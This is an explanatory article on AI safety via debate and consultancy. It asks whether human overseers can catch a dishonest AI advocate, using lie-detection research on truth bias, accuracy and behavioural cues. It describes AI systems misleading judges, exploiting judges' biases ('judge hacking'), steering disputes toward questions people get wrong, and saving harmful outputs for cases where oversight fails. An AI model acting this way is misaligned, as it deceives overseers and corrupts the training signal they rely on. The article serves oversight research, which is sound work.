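# Can Human Overseers Detect a Dishonest AI Advocate?

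## Why AI oversight raises an old question about lie detection

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. In several proposed solutions, one or more AI systems argue for an answer, and a human judge who knows less about the subject than they do decides whether to accept it. An AI that argues for a false answer is roughly like a liar addressing a listener, and psychologists have studied how well listeners detect lies for decades. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarizes the literature as showing that people distinguish lies from truths at about the rate of chance and tend to believe what they are told. It is less clear how far these findings apply to a person judging an AI, because the judge's task in the oversight proposals differs somewhat from the subject's task in a lie detection experiment.

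### How human verdicts train AI systems

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give, and then adjust the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. AI raters now do some of this work, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that their labels can be brittle. People also select training data, audit finished systems and monitor them at work. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe human judgments as critical at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want.

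People can approve of an output that is wrong. A person reading computer code, for instance, often cannot tell whether it will run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever wins approval, and raters approve of persuasive errors as much as persuasive truths.

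### Debate and consultancy

One proposed remedy is to have a second AI look for flaws that the judge would miss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, describes the procedure. Two AI advocates receive the same question. Each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which advocate gave the most true and useful information. Only one advocate can win, and developers train both to do so. After training, the developers can use an opening answer without running the debate. Each advocate picks its own answer, which may be the same as the other's, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

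Experimenters who want to know whether judges can catch a dishonest advocate (one that argues for an answer it has reason to think false, whether by false statements or by misleading use of true ones) cannot wait for one to turn up, so they assign the answers. Michael and colleagues did this with science fiction stories. Suppose that a captain in one story turns her ship around, and the question is why. One answer is that she wants to rescue her pilot, which is correct; the other is that the fuel is running out. Both advocates have read the story and the judge has not. The debate then runs as follows:

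1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and states how probable each one seems.
2. The advocates write opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
3. The judge reads both statements, comments or asks questions, and revises the probabilities.
4. The first advocate replies, then the second, and the judge responds again.
5. The judge ends the debate after any round, and the last stated probabilities are the verdict.

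An advocate could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 quoted word for word from the story. Software marked these quotations as genuine, so they were the only part of the debate that an advocate could not fabricate. The average story ran to about 27,700 characters, so the two sides together could quote at most 1.8% of it per round. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ended after the first round with 90% on the correct answer scored −0.15, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.32. Under this rule, judges who overstate their confidence score worse on average. The penalty for each extra round discourages them from waiting until the advocates have quoted the whole story.

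In consultancy, the comparison procedure, the judge hears from a single advocate, who is randomly assigned to argue for the rescue or for the fuel, with no opponent to object. Judge and advocate alternate until the judge has heard enough. The advocate's allowances are doubled so that the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. A judge who always believed the advocate would be right half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer in this way when they think the system knows more than they do. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. A model may drift into misleading its raters under ordinary training, but the advocate in consultancy is instructed to mislead the judge in half of all sessions.

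### The premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their clearest illustration is a counting problem. Suppose an advocate misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. The advocate must also give a count for each half of the range. Since the two counts have to add up to the total, at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent, who can count the primes, identifies a half with a wrong count, and the advocate must divide that half in the same way. After about twenty divisions, the two sides disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

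The general result comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. Given a proposed answer and no opposing advocate, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two opposing advocates who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the advocates have unlimited computing power.

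In the counting example, the opponent finds the lie, and the judge only has to recognise a good refutation, not sense that somebody is lying. If the premise holds for people, it might matter little that they are poor at detecting lies.

Irving and colleagues had slight evidence that debate favors the honest side. In their one formal test, an image classifier judged which handwritten digit a picture showed. It was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When an honest advocate and a lying one first committed to their answers and then chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. With human judges, they ran only informal games about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found lying extremely difficult. They wrote that whether honesty has the advantage in any given setting is an empirical matter. They worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an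 argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and doubted that judges could follow arguments that relied on unfamiliar concepts. For questions beyond the judge's reach, they considered honest ignorance acceptable but warned that successful lies could be disastrous.

### What had to be tested on people

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) turned these worries into a programme of experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the advocates as well as the judge. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. Most people are unpractised liars, so an honest advocate's win over one shows little about how the judge would fare against a system trained to win.

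They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it. A judge able to follow an argument and drop a mistaken view would reach answers beyond his or her own powers, while one too attached to a bias would reward the advocate who played to it. Between the two they supposed a threshold of ability, and they did not know on which side of it people fall. They listed seven things to find out:

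- how well people judge without training
- whether good judges can be told from bad ones
- whether skill in one subject carries over to another
- whether training helps
- which questions people answer best
- whether restrictions on the advocates make judging easier
- whether groups do better than individuals

Their own trials with experts in theoretical computer science showed how much a judge's verdict can depend on details. In one trial, a lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert never noticed, and the judge sided with the dishonest expert. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge, including those who saw only the transcript, picked the honest expert.

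Lie detection researchers had already studied several of the seven questions in people, sometimes for decades. None of Irving and Askell's 58 references is a study of lie detection; the psychology they cite concerns biases in judgment, forecasting, moral reasoning and group decisions. The 2018 paper cites no lie detection studies either, and takes its psychology from research on belief bias. Irving and Askell did share the field's assumption that human liars give themselves away. They named tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to invent a plausible lie. They treated all three as contamination, because an honest advocate might win through the liar's "tells", which an AI would not have. They noted that a judge could ruin the test in the photograph game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar struggles to invent at speed.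 Michael and colleagues later guarded against delay as a clue by hiding each advocate's latest statement from the judge until both had submitted one, because the dishonest side often took longer.

Removing tells was sound experimental design. But lie detection research covers listeners as much as liars, and its findings on how readily people believe what they hear are directly relevant to the first of the seven questions.

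The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has since taken up the programme under the name of systematic human error. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda considers a model that produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle but not immediately apparent. Developers train the model on ratings from people who know less about the task than it does, and who have limited attention, prior beliefs, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. The agenda asks how this process can still yield a model whose outputs are good. One of the sub-problems AISI lists is very close to lie detection. AISI starts from the view that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness by surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals.

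Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training because such mistakes favour no particular strategy. But an advocate can learn to produce systematic mistakes, which judges make reliably. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for this exploitation of a judge's biases and prior beliefs.

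Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to state how much error a debate could tolerate. He considered the assumption that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ. The choice of μ matters because advocates trained to win might steer most of their disputes into the questions people get wrong. If people err on only two in every hundred questions they normally meet, but most disputes fall on those two, the judge's good average offers no protection. The same caution applies to any accuracy rate that psychologists measure on ordinary lies.

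### Three ways to miss a dishonest advocate

Failing to detect a dishonest advocate can mean that the judge accepted a wrong answer, believed a false statement, or did not notice an intent to mislead. These failures tend to occur together in an ordinary lie, but in a debate one can easily occur without the others.

In the captain example, the advocate for the fuel answer might quote the engineer worrying about the tanks but omit the later page where they turn out to be full. The quotation is genuine, so the judge has no false statement to catch but still reaches the wrong answer. The advocate for the rescue answer might invent a conversation, and a judge who believes it misses the lie but still answers correctly. An advocate might also misread the story and argue for the fuel answer in good faith, in which case a judge looking for signs of deceit would find none.

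For oversight, a wrong answer usually matters more than the intent behind it, because the verdict on the answer feeds back into training. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. There may also be no intent to detect. Irving and Askell observed that a system trained on human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that do safety research, which could produce badly misleading assessments without intending to sabotage the work. Intent still matters in some settings. Buhl and colleagues consider a system that deliberately saves its harmful outputs for cases where human judgment fails, and in that situation the number of errors is less informative than the plan behind them.

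Lie detection studies mostly measure the other two failures. In the usual experiment, the experimenter tells some people to lie and others to tell the truth, and judges try to tell which are lying. The speakers know the facts, so false statements and the intent to deceive occur together, and normally no second speaker contests the account.

One recent experiment suggests that skill at noticing deceit would not be enough for overseers to reach the right answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges had to name a culprit based on a debate, and in some debates one side exploited a cognitive bias, for instance by being wordy. Of the 164 judges who correctly reported that a bias was at work, 54.3% named the right culprit, compared with 48.1% of the 133 who missed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges who could also say which side was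 using the bias were less likely to follow that side, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

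## How accurately people detect lies, and why they tend to believe

In most lie detection experiments, judges watch recordings of people lying or telling the truth, for instance about a news event, and decide whether each statement is a lie. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right half the time. The judge normally doesn't know the speaker, has nothing to check the statement against and has no time to think it over.

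In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled every English-language study of this kind they could find up to September 2005. Their sample covers 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. They left out studies in which the judges had training, knew the speaker or had help from a device such as a polygraph. In the typical study, 41 judges each watched 16 people make one 52-second statement apiece.

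On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, slightly worse than a coin toss. Results varied little from study to study. The best of 292 groups of judges scored 73% and the worst 31%, but the middle half scored between 50% and 58%, and the extreme scores came from small samples. In one large study, 161 people made a total of 10,304 judgments, 54.3% of them correct.

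Bond and DePaulo found that people detect lies slightly better than they would by guessing, with four more correct verdicts in every hundred. Measured against the spread among judges, this average advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. However, judges differ so little in accuracy that even a small advantage looks large on this measure.

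### What changes accuracy, and what changes belief

Bond and DePaulo also compared studies done under different conditions. The averages below show how often judges were right and how often they called a statement true.

| Condition | Verdicts correct | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound without picture | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Sound and picture | 54.0% | 56.3% |
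| Speaker has no special reason to succeed | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Speaker has a special reason to succeed | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Judge is talking with the speaker | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Judge watches the speaker talk with someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Judge has no relevant profession | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Judge is a police officer, auditor or other expert | 54.5% | 52.3% |

Across these studies, accuracy varies by about four points, while readiness to believe varies by thirteen. Because the studies differ in many ways at once, experiments that vary a single factor are better evidence of cause and effect.

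In such experiments, judges who saw only a silent picture were less accurate than judges who could hear the speaker or read a transcript. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to people's image of a liar as someone visibly tormented, who fidgets and looks away, because a silent picture gives the judge little else to go on. Judges who read a transcript were about as accurate as those who listened or watched with sound. This is somewhat reassuring for a judge reading a debate between two AI systems, although accuracy was low to begin with. In the few experiments that compared the two, readers were also less inclined to believe a statement than people who watched it with sound.

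Talking with the speaker seems to make people more trusting. Five experiments compared the speaker's conversation partner with an onlooker. The partner was more likely to think the speaker was honest, but was no better or worse at telling lies from truths. This suggests that being able to question the advocates does not by itself protect a debate judge against lies.

Judges were also slightly more accurate when they had seen the speaker before (55.9%, against 52.3% when they had not), and unrehearsed lies were a little easier to spot than prepared ones.

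Professional experience made no reliable difference to accuracy. The 2,842 experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Their small lead in the table disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. In the 19 studies where experts and laypeople judged the same statements, the laypeople did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

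### Whether low stakes explain the poor results

A student who lies about a film for an experiment has little to fear. Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expression, and Wallace Friesen argued that high-stakes lies are different because the liar has strong feelings to hide, such as guilt or fear of being caught, and these feelings show. If so, the 54% figure might be a poor guide to how well people detect the lies that matter most.

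The experiments give this objection some support. In 20 studies that varied the speakers' motivation, judges told lies from truths slightly better when the speakers had a reason to succeed, by 0.17 standard deviations. That is less than half of people's small average advantage over guessing. When different studies are compared, as in the table, motivation made almost no difference to accuracy. It did make speakers look less honest, and Bond and DePaulo suspect that this happened to liars and truth-tellers alike, because an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved also looks nervous. Researchers have also studied murderers' lies and lies told in criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for high-stakes lies remains within a few percentage points of 50%.

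Later experiments raised the stakes in other ways. *Why Don't People Lie More* describes one in which students recorded 200 videos, half true and half false, with an incentive to convince their audience. The judges had an incentive to guess correctly, which only about one group of judges in eight had in the older studies. These judges still did little better than chance. The speakers had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, so they overestimated how easily viewers would detect their lies.

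*Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment* tested a less artificial case. In its experiment, 243 people played a trivia game with a partner whom the experimenters had told to encourage cheating. Professional interviewers then questioned them. Some of the liars had the experimenter's permission to lie and others did not. The interviewers' accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, and they got confessions from 58% of the liars with permission and 79% of those without. The top of that range is well above 54%, but these interviewers could ask questions, and when a liar confessed they did not have to judge the liar's behaviour.

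The stakes for the judge might matter as well. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) propose that people who witness a lie may pick up accurate information unconsciously, and become aware of it only when being deceived would be worse for them than showing distrust. This would explain why judges do badly in a laboratory, where believing a lie has no consequences for them. The incentive experiment is some evidence against this proposal, though a modest payment may be too small to test it.

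High stakes probably make some liars easier to catch, but nothing here suggests that they make unaided observers good at detecting lies. The benefit may not extend to written arguments, because DePaulo's version of the hypothesis, that trying hard to deceive makes people worse at it, does not apply when judges see only a transcript.

### Individual ability and the "wizards"

People differ very little in their ability to detect lies, according to Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis, published in 2008. The near-chance average therefore probably doesn't hide a few talented people whom a company could hire as overseers. Scores on a lie detection test always differ, but luck alone produces large differences on a short test. If everyone had exactly a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 statements, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Bond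 and DePaulo estimated that less than one point of variation remained after subtracting luck. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they told lies from truths. Speakers also differed in how credible they seemed, which influenced the verdict more than anything about the judge.

*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* likewise describes differences in lie-detection ability as very small. It adds that generally trusting people show more truth bias but are neither better nor worse at detecting lies.

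The best-known claim that some people are exceptionally good at detecting lies came from Maureen O'Sullivan and Ekman, who reported in 2004 that they had found 29 "wizards" of lie detection after testing thousands of people. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the result. On a test of ten statements, for example, a person who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, so about 107 of 10,000 guessers would do so. If each person instead had the average 54% chance of judging each statement correctly, about 200 would. Further tests remove most of the lucky ones, but if the first group is large enough, some will pass those too. O'Sullivan defended the claim, and Bond and Uysal allowed that real wizards might exist. To show that they do, researchers would have to choose candidates using one set of tests, then test them on many new statements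 and count every result.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether good judges of debates can be distinguished from bad ones. For lie detection, it appears they can't, because people hardly differ in that ability. But people clearly differ in other abilities that judges use, such as following an argument or checking a calculation, so a company might still be able to select good judges of debates. It would have to test them on debates, because a high score at spotting liars is mostly luck.

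### Separating sensitivity from truth bias

A judge can catch more lies by accusing more people. To separate this from real skill, psychologists use signal detection theory, which assumes that each statement gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of dishonesty. Lies give a somewhat stronger impression on average, but some truths seem more dishonest than some lies. The judge calls a statement a lie when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from lies and the average from truths, in standard deviations, and it does not depend on where the judge sets the threshold.

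The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, here 47%. The false alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies, here 100% − 61% = 39%. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

A d′ of zero means that lies and truths give the same impression. At a d′ of 0.20, the bell curves for lies and truths overlap by about 92%, and a randomly chosen lie seems more dishonest than a randomly chosen truth only about 56% of the time. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups of judges and got a slightly higher average of 0.24.

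The same two rates also give the position of the threshold, c:

c = −½ × [z(0.47) + z(0.39)] ≈ 0.18

An unbiased judge would have a c of zero. The positive value means that judges need a stronger impression of dishonesty than an unbiased judge would before they call a statement a lie. This is the truth bias, and it also shows in the percentages, since judges called about 57% of statements true when only half were.

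The bias explains why people judge truths so much more accurately than lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* points out that this follows from arithmetic. A judge with no skill who called 57% of statements true at random would correctly judge 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies. Real judges correctly judged 61% and 47%, so skill adds about four points to each figure, and the gap between them comes from the bias. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the statement is honest, a pattern that communication researcher Timothy Levine and his colleagues named the veracity effect.

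Levine (2021) says in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that warning judges about possible deception reduces their truth bias, but that suspicious judges lose about as much accuracy on truths as they gain on lies. If the average judge became as suspicious as he or she is now trusting, with d′ still at 0.20, the judge would catch 61% of lies but believe only 47% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, overall accuracy would remain at 54%.

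Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that distrust made judges worse at detecting lies overall, to the point of finding honest speakers more deceitful than liars. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, attribute part of the effect to a greater reliance on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts the finding because the effect in the second of the two experiments was more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. He argues that behaviour such as blinking or looking away is uninformative, and that it would have to be a strong sign of honesty to mislead judges that badly. He suspects that the experiments used an unusual set of speakers, in which honest people happened to look shifty and liars did not. That is plausible given how much speakers differ in credibility. Neither side thinks that general distrust improves detection.

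### Why people believe by default

Levine's 2014 truth-default theory explains the bias as a consequence of how communication works. Conversation would hardly be possible if listeners had to verify every statement before accepting it, a burden Levine calls unthinkable in *When to believe lies*. People therefore presume honesty without thinking about it. This presumption is usually correct because most people are honest most of the time. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster, the most common number of lies reported for the past day was zero, and a small minority told most of the lies.

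According to the theory, a listener leaves this default only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a contradiction, a conflict with known facts or a warning from somebody else. A strong enough trigger takes the listener past a first threshold, into suspicion, and the listener starts to look for evidence. If that evidence is strong enough, the listener crosses a second threshold and concludes that the speaker lied. Otherwise the listener may stay suspicious for a while or go back to believing the speaker.

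On this view, the usual experiment understates how trusting people are, because asking whether a speaker is lying triggers suspicion. David Clare and Levine tested this by having people list their thoughts about what a speaker had said, before anyone mentioned deception. Fewer than 5% wrote anything about honesty. Levine also points to experiments in which an experimenter's assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, so he puts their accuracy at detecting the lie near zero rather than at 54%. A debate judge already knows that one side may be wrong, but someone asking a chatbot an everyday question may never consider that its answer could be.

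The theory also explains why accuracy is slightly above chance. Levine proposes that a few people are such poor liars that nearly everyone sees through them. If only 16% of liars gave themselves away completely and judges guessed about everyone else, accuracy would be 54%. The other speakers pull accuracy towards chance, because how honest they seem has little to do with how honest they are.

Chris Street, a psychologist, offers a rival explanation. In *ALIED*, Street (2015) argues that when people have little good information about a particular statement, such as a confession, they rely more on general knowledge about the setting, such as how often salespeople lie. Since they usually deal with honest people, they guess that the speaker is honest. Street (2016) calls the bias "a smart guess in a low diagnostic world". The same reasoning should produce a lie bias in settings where people expect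 lies, and Street cites research in which police officers show one. He also cites evidence that people can lean towards disbelief as quickly and easily as towards belief, which would be odd if belief were a fixed starting point.

Street's main objection to truth-default theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. Anything that leads someone to call a statement a lie can be counted as a trigger afterwards, which makes the theory hard to refute. This is a fair criticism of the theory's predictive power, but the thought-listing result is hard to explain if people are always weighing the odds of a lie. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) has since compared the two accounts.

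Levine's and Street's accounts raise somewhat different worries about oversight. If Levine is right, the greatest danger is that nobody thinks to question an answer. In Street's account, the judge's expectations matter more. A judge who believes that a system is nearly always truthful will resolve doubtful cases in its favour, and will be wrong more often if that belief is out of date. Street notes that a sensible guess need not be accurate. It works only if the judge's beliefs about the setting match the facts.

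### What the base rate does to a judge's verdicts

Both accounts treat trust as reasonable where lies are rare, and the size of the advantage can be worked out. Let p be the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. If judges recognize 47% of lies and 61% of truths whatever the base rate, then

accuracy = p × 0.47 + (1 − p) × 0.61

Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed this straight-line relationship in 2001. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. The average judge correctly identifies 47 of the lies and 549 of the 900 truths, so 596 verdicts, or about 60%, are right. The judge also accuses 351 honest speakers, so only 47 of the 398 accusations, or about 12%, are correct. A judge who believes every statement is right 90% of the time but catches no lies.

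| Share of statements that are lies | Verdicts correct | Accusations that are correct | Believed statements that are lies | Score of a judge who never accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 9% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 46% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 89% | 10% |

The judge's opinion changes the odds of a lie very little at any base rate. When one statement in ten is a lie, the probability that a statement is a lie rises from 10% to 12% if the judge calls it dishonest and falls to 9% if the judge calls it honest.

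The usual design, with half lies and half truths, is also unusually favorable to human judges. By the formula, the average judge scores higher than someone who believes everything only when more than about 45% of statements are lies. Above about 54%, someone who disbelieves everything scores higher than the judge. Nearly all the experiments fall between those two figures. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis in the journal *Communication Research* of Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, discusses truth bias, the veracity effect and this reliance on equal numbers from the standpoint of truth-default theory. The base rate matters because the judges' 54% accuracy is an average of two quite different rates, one for truths and one for lies. With a different mix of lies and truths, judges who behaved in exactly the same way would get a different score.

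The formula assumes that judges do not adjust to their surroundings, which is disputed. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine* (2015) defends a rival view, interpersonal deception theory, on which liar and listener react to each other as they talk. It rejects a test that had favoured the straight-line model, and cites data in which people's judgments shift with how deceptive the messages are. Street would also expect judges to become more suspicious where they expect lies. Bond and DePaulo assumed that suspicion does not follow the actual rate of lying when they estimated accuracy at roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. If judges do adjust, these figures are too pessimistic, because a judge who has learned that lies are rare, for example, will accuse fewer people and make fewer mistakes. But adjusting would only move the judge's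 threshold for calling something a lie, and the ability to tell lies from truths would remain at a d′ of about 0.20.

### When trusting by default fails an overseer

Levine recommends trust where honesty predominates and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where deception is common or damaging. The amount of harm matters as much as the frequency of lies. Suppose that believing a lie does k times as much harm as rejecting a truth, and that one statement in ten is a lie. Accepting everything is then better than rejecting everything as long as k is below 9. The average judge's verdict hardly changes this threshold. Rejecting a statement that the judge finds dishonest is better once k exceeds about 7.5, and rejecting one that the judge finds honest is better once k exceeds about 10.4. Outside that range, the best decision is the same whatever the judge concludes. An overseer who fears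 one disastrous falsehood among many useful answers may face a k far above 10, and rejecting everything would mean giving up the use of the system.

An overseer may not know the base rate of lies either, and that rate may change. Bond and DePaulo remark that liars who can choose where to lie should choose the settings in which people are most trusting. Training on human approval could have a similar effect. A judge like the average one in these studies approves 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so honest statements earn approval only eight percentage points more often. If some kind of false statement is slightly more convincing than the average lie, that advantage disappears, and training on the verdicts of a trusting judge will make such statements more common, even if the trust was sensible when lies were rare.

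Believing people by default is less risky in everyday life because people often discover lies later. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. They seldom mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Discovery usually took days, weeks or months and depended on physical evidence or information from other people. Someone who learns that a friend has lied can then stop trusting them, but an overseer judging answers that nobody can check may never learn of a lie, or may learn of it only after the mistaken approval has shaped the AI system.

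In a debate with assigned answers, the judge knows that one of the two answers is wrong and cannot accept both, so a general readiness to believe does not favour either advocate. It can still mislead the judge, who may accept a false statement that the other side has no room to answer, or leave two incompatible accounts unresolved and decide on impression. In consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, so a readiness to believe favours whichever answer that advocate defends.

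More suspicion would not solve this. If one statement in ten is a lie, the suspicious judge described earlier, who catches 61% of lies and believes 47% of truths, would be right only 48% of the time, compared with 60% for the trusting judge. The overseer needs a higher d′. At that rate of lying, the trusting judge, who catches 47% of lies, could wrongly accuse only about 5% of honest speakers, instead of 39%, if half of the accusations were to be correct. That would take a d′ of about 1.55, more than seven times the average in these experiments.

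## Why behavioural cues fail, and how much training helps

Psychologists call a feature of someone's face, voice, posture or story a cue if it might differ between lies and truths. They have offered two explanations for why people who can observe so many cues detect lies little better than chance. The wrong-cue explanation is that good cues exist but people watch for others, such as averted eyes. The weak-cue explanation is that liars and honest people behave so similarly that even someone who knew the best cues would often be wrong. How much training could help overseers depends on which explanation is right, because training can teach people to look for different cues but cannot make those cues more reliable.

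People hold mistaken beliefs about liars. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites a survey of 58 countries. In 51 of them, the most common belief was that liars avoid eye contact. People also say that liars fidget, shift about and stumble over their words. A survey cannot show whether people act on these beliefs when they judge someone.

### How weakly most cues relate to lying

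*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. Many of the cues had little or no visible link to lying. Across 88 cues, the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was 0.10 standard deviations. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues note in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023) that the two groups therefore overlap by 96%. A judge who made the best possible use of one such cue would be right about 52% of the time.

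Eye contact and most kinds of fidgeting were among the useless cues. The better cues were mostly in what speakers said. Liars gave fewer details, and their accounts were somewhat less plausible and less logically ordered. Their accounts also had fewer of the small imperfections of honest ones, such as correcting oneself or admitting to forgetting something. Liars seemed more tense and spoke in a slightly higher voice. The differences were larger when speakers had a reason to succeed, particularly when their self-image was at stake rather than just money.

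These results make the weak-cue explanation plausible, but they don't rule out that judges ignore the few good cues and rely on the many bad ones.

### The lens model

Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to find out how much each explanation contributes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed this model for judgments based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. Suppose a musician plays one tune several times, trying to convey a different emotion each time, and a listener guesses the emotion. The listener may guess badly because the performances hardly differ. The listener may also respond inconsistently to the same sounds, or take loud playing for joy when the musician meant anger.

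For lies, the calculation has three steps, each of which produces a correlation (a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two things go together):

1. *Behaviour to lie.* Researchers score each speaker on several cues and find the formula that best predicts from those cues who is lying. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the truth shows how much the cues reveal.
2. *Behaviour to verdict.* Using the same cues, they find the formula that best predicts whom the judges will call a liar. This correlation shows how closely the verdicts follow the cues.
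3. *Match.* They compare what the two formulas predict for the same speakers. The correlation would be 1 if judges gave the cues the same relative weights as the best formula, and negative if they tended to read the cues backwards.

If the two formulas' errors are unrelated, the judges' accuracy, also expressed as a correlation, is the product of the three:

accuracy = (behaviour to lie) × (behaviour to verdict) × (match)

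If the wrong-cue explanation is right, the cues people rely on should be a poor match for the cues that indicate lying, whereas if the weak-cue explanation is right, behaviour should be only weakly linked to lying.

### What the four meta-analyses found

Hartwig and Bond first examined which cues correlated with observers' judgments that a speaker was lying, pooling data on 66 cues from 153 groups of speakers. They then compared the results with data from DePaulo and colleagues on how cues correlated with actual lying. A minus sign in the table means that more of the cue is associated with being honest, or with being judged honest.

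| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Sensory information | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Plausibility of the account | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Logical structure | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| Ambivalence or inner discrepancy | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Uncertain-sounding voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Apparent competence | −0.02 | −0.59 |

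Eye contact, the cue to lying that people name most often in surveys, has little to do with whom they disbelieve. They disbelieve speakers whose stories lack detail, are implausible or are inconsistent, which are roughly the right cues to use. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people do not know which cues they use, and that people's intuitions about who is lying are better than their beliefs about how to tell.

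Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each of 57 cues correlated with judges' verdicts and with actual lying. The two sets of correlations matched fairly closely (r = 0.59). Judges mostly went wrong by overreacting to the cues. The average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with verdicts but only 0.09 with lying. After Hartwig and Bond adjusted for this overreaction, arm movements were the only cue for which the two correlations still clearly disagreed. They found no cue that judges reliably interpreted in the wrong direction.

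Their third analysis used 25 groups of speakers for whom the same researchers had measured both lying and verdicts. The match was closer here (r = 0.72), but it ranged from −0.68 to 0.97, so in a few experiments judges read the cues largely the wrong way round. Judges were more accurate in experiments where the match was better.

The fourth analysis put numbers into the equation:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

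The match is nearly perfect, at 0.93, and the link from behaviour to lie is the weakest of the three. If judges weighed the cues perfectly and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If instead their verdicts followed the cues with complete consistency, it would rise to 0.33. If only the cues improved, and revealed every lie, accuracy would reach 0.59. Hartwig and Bond report that in other fields, such as medicine or hiring, cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, and that people's judgments reach 0.56.

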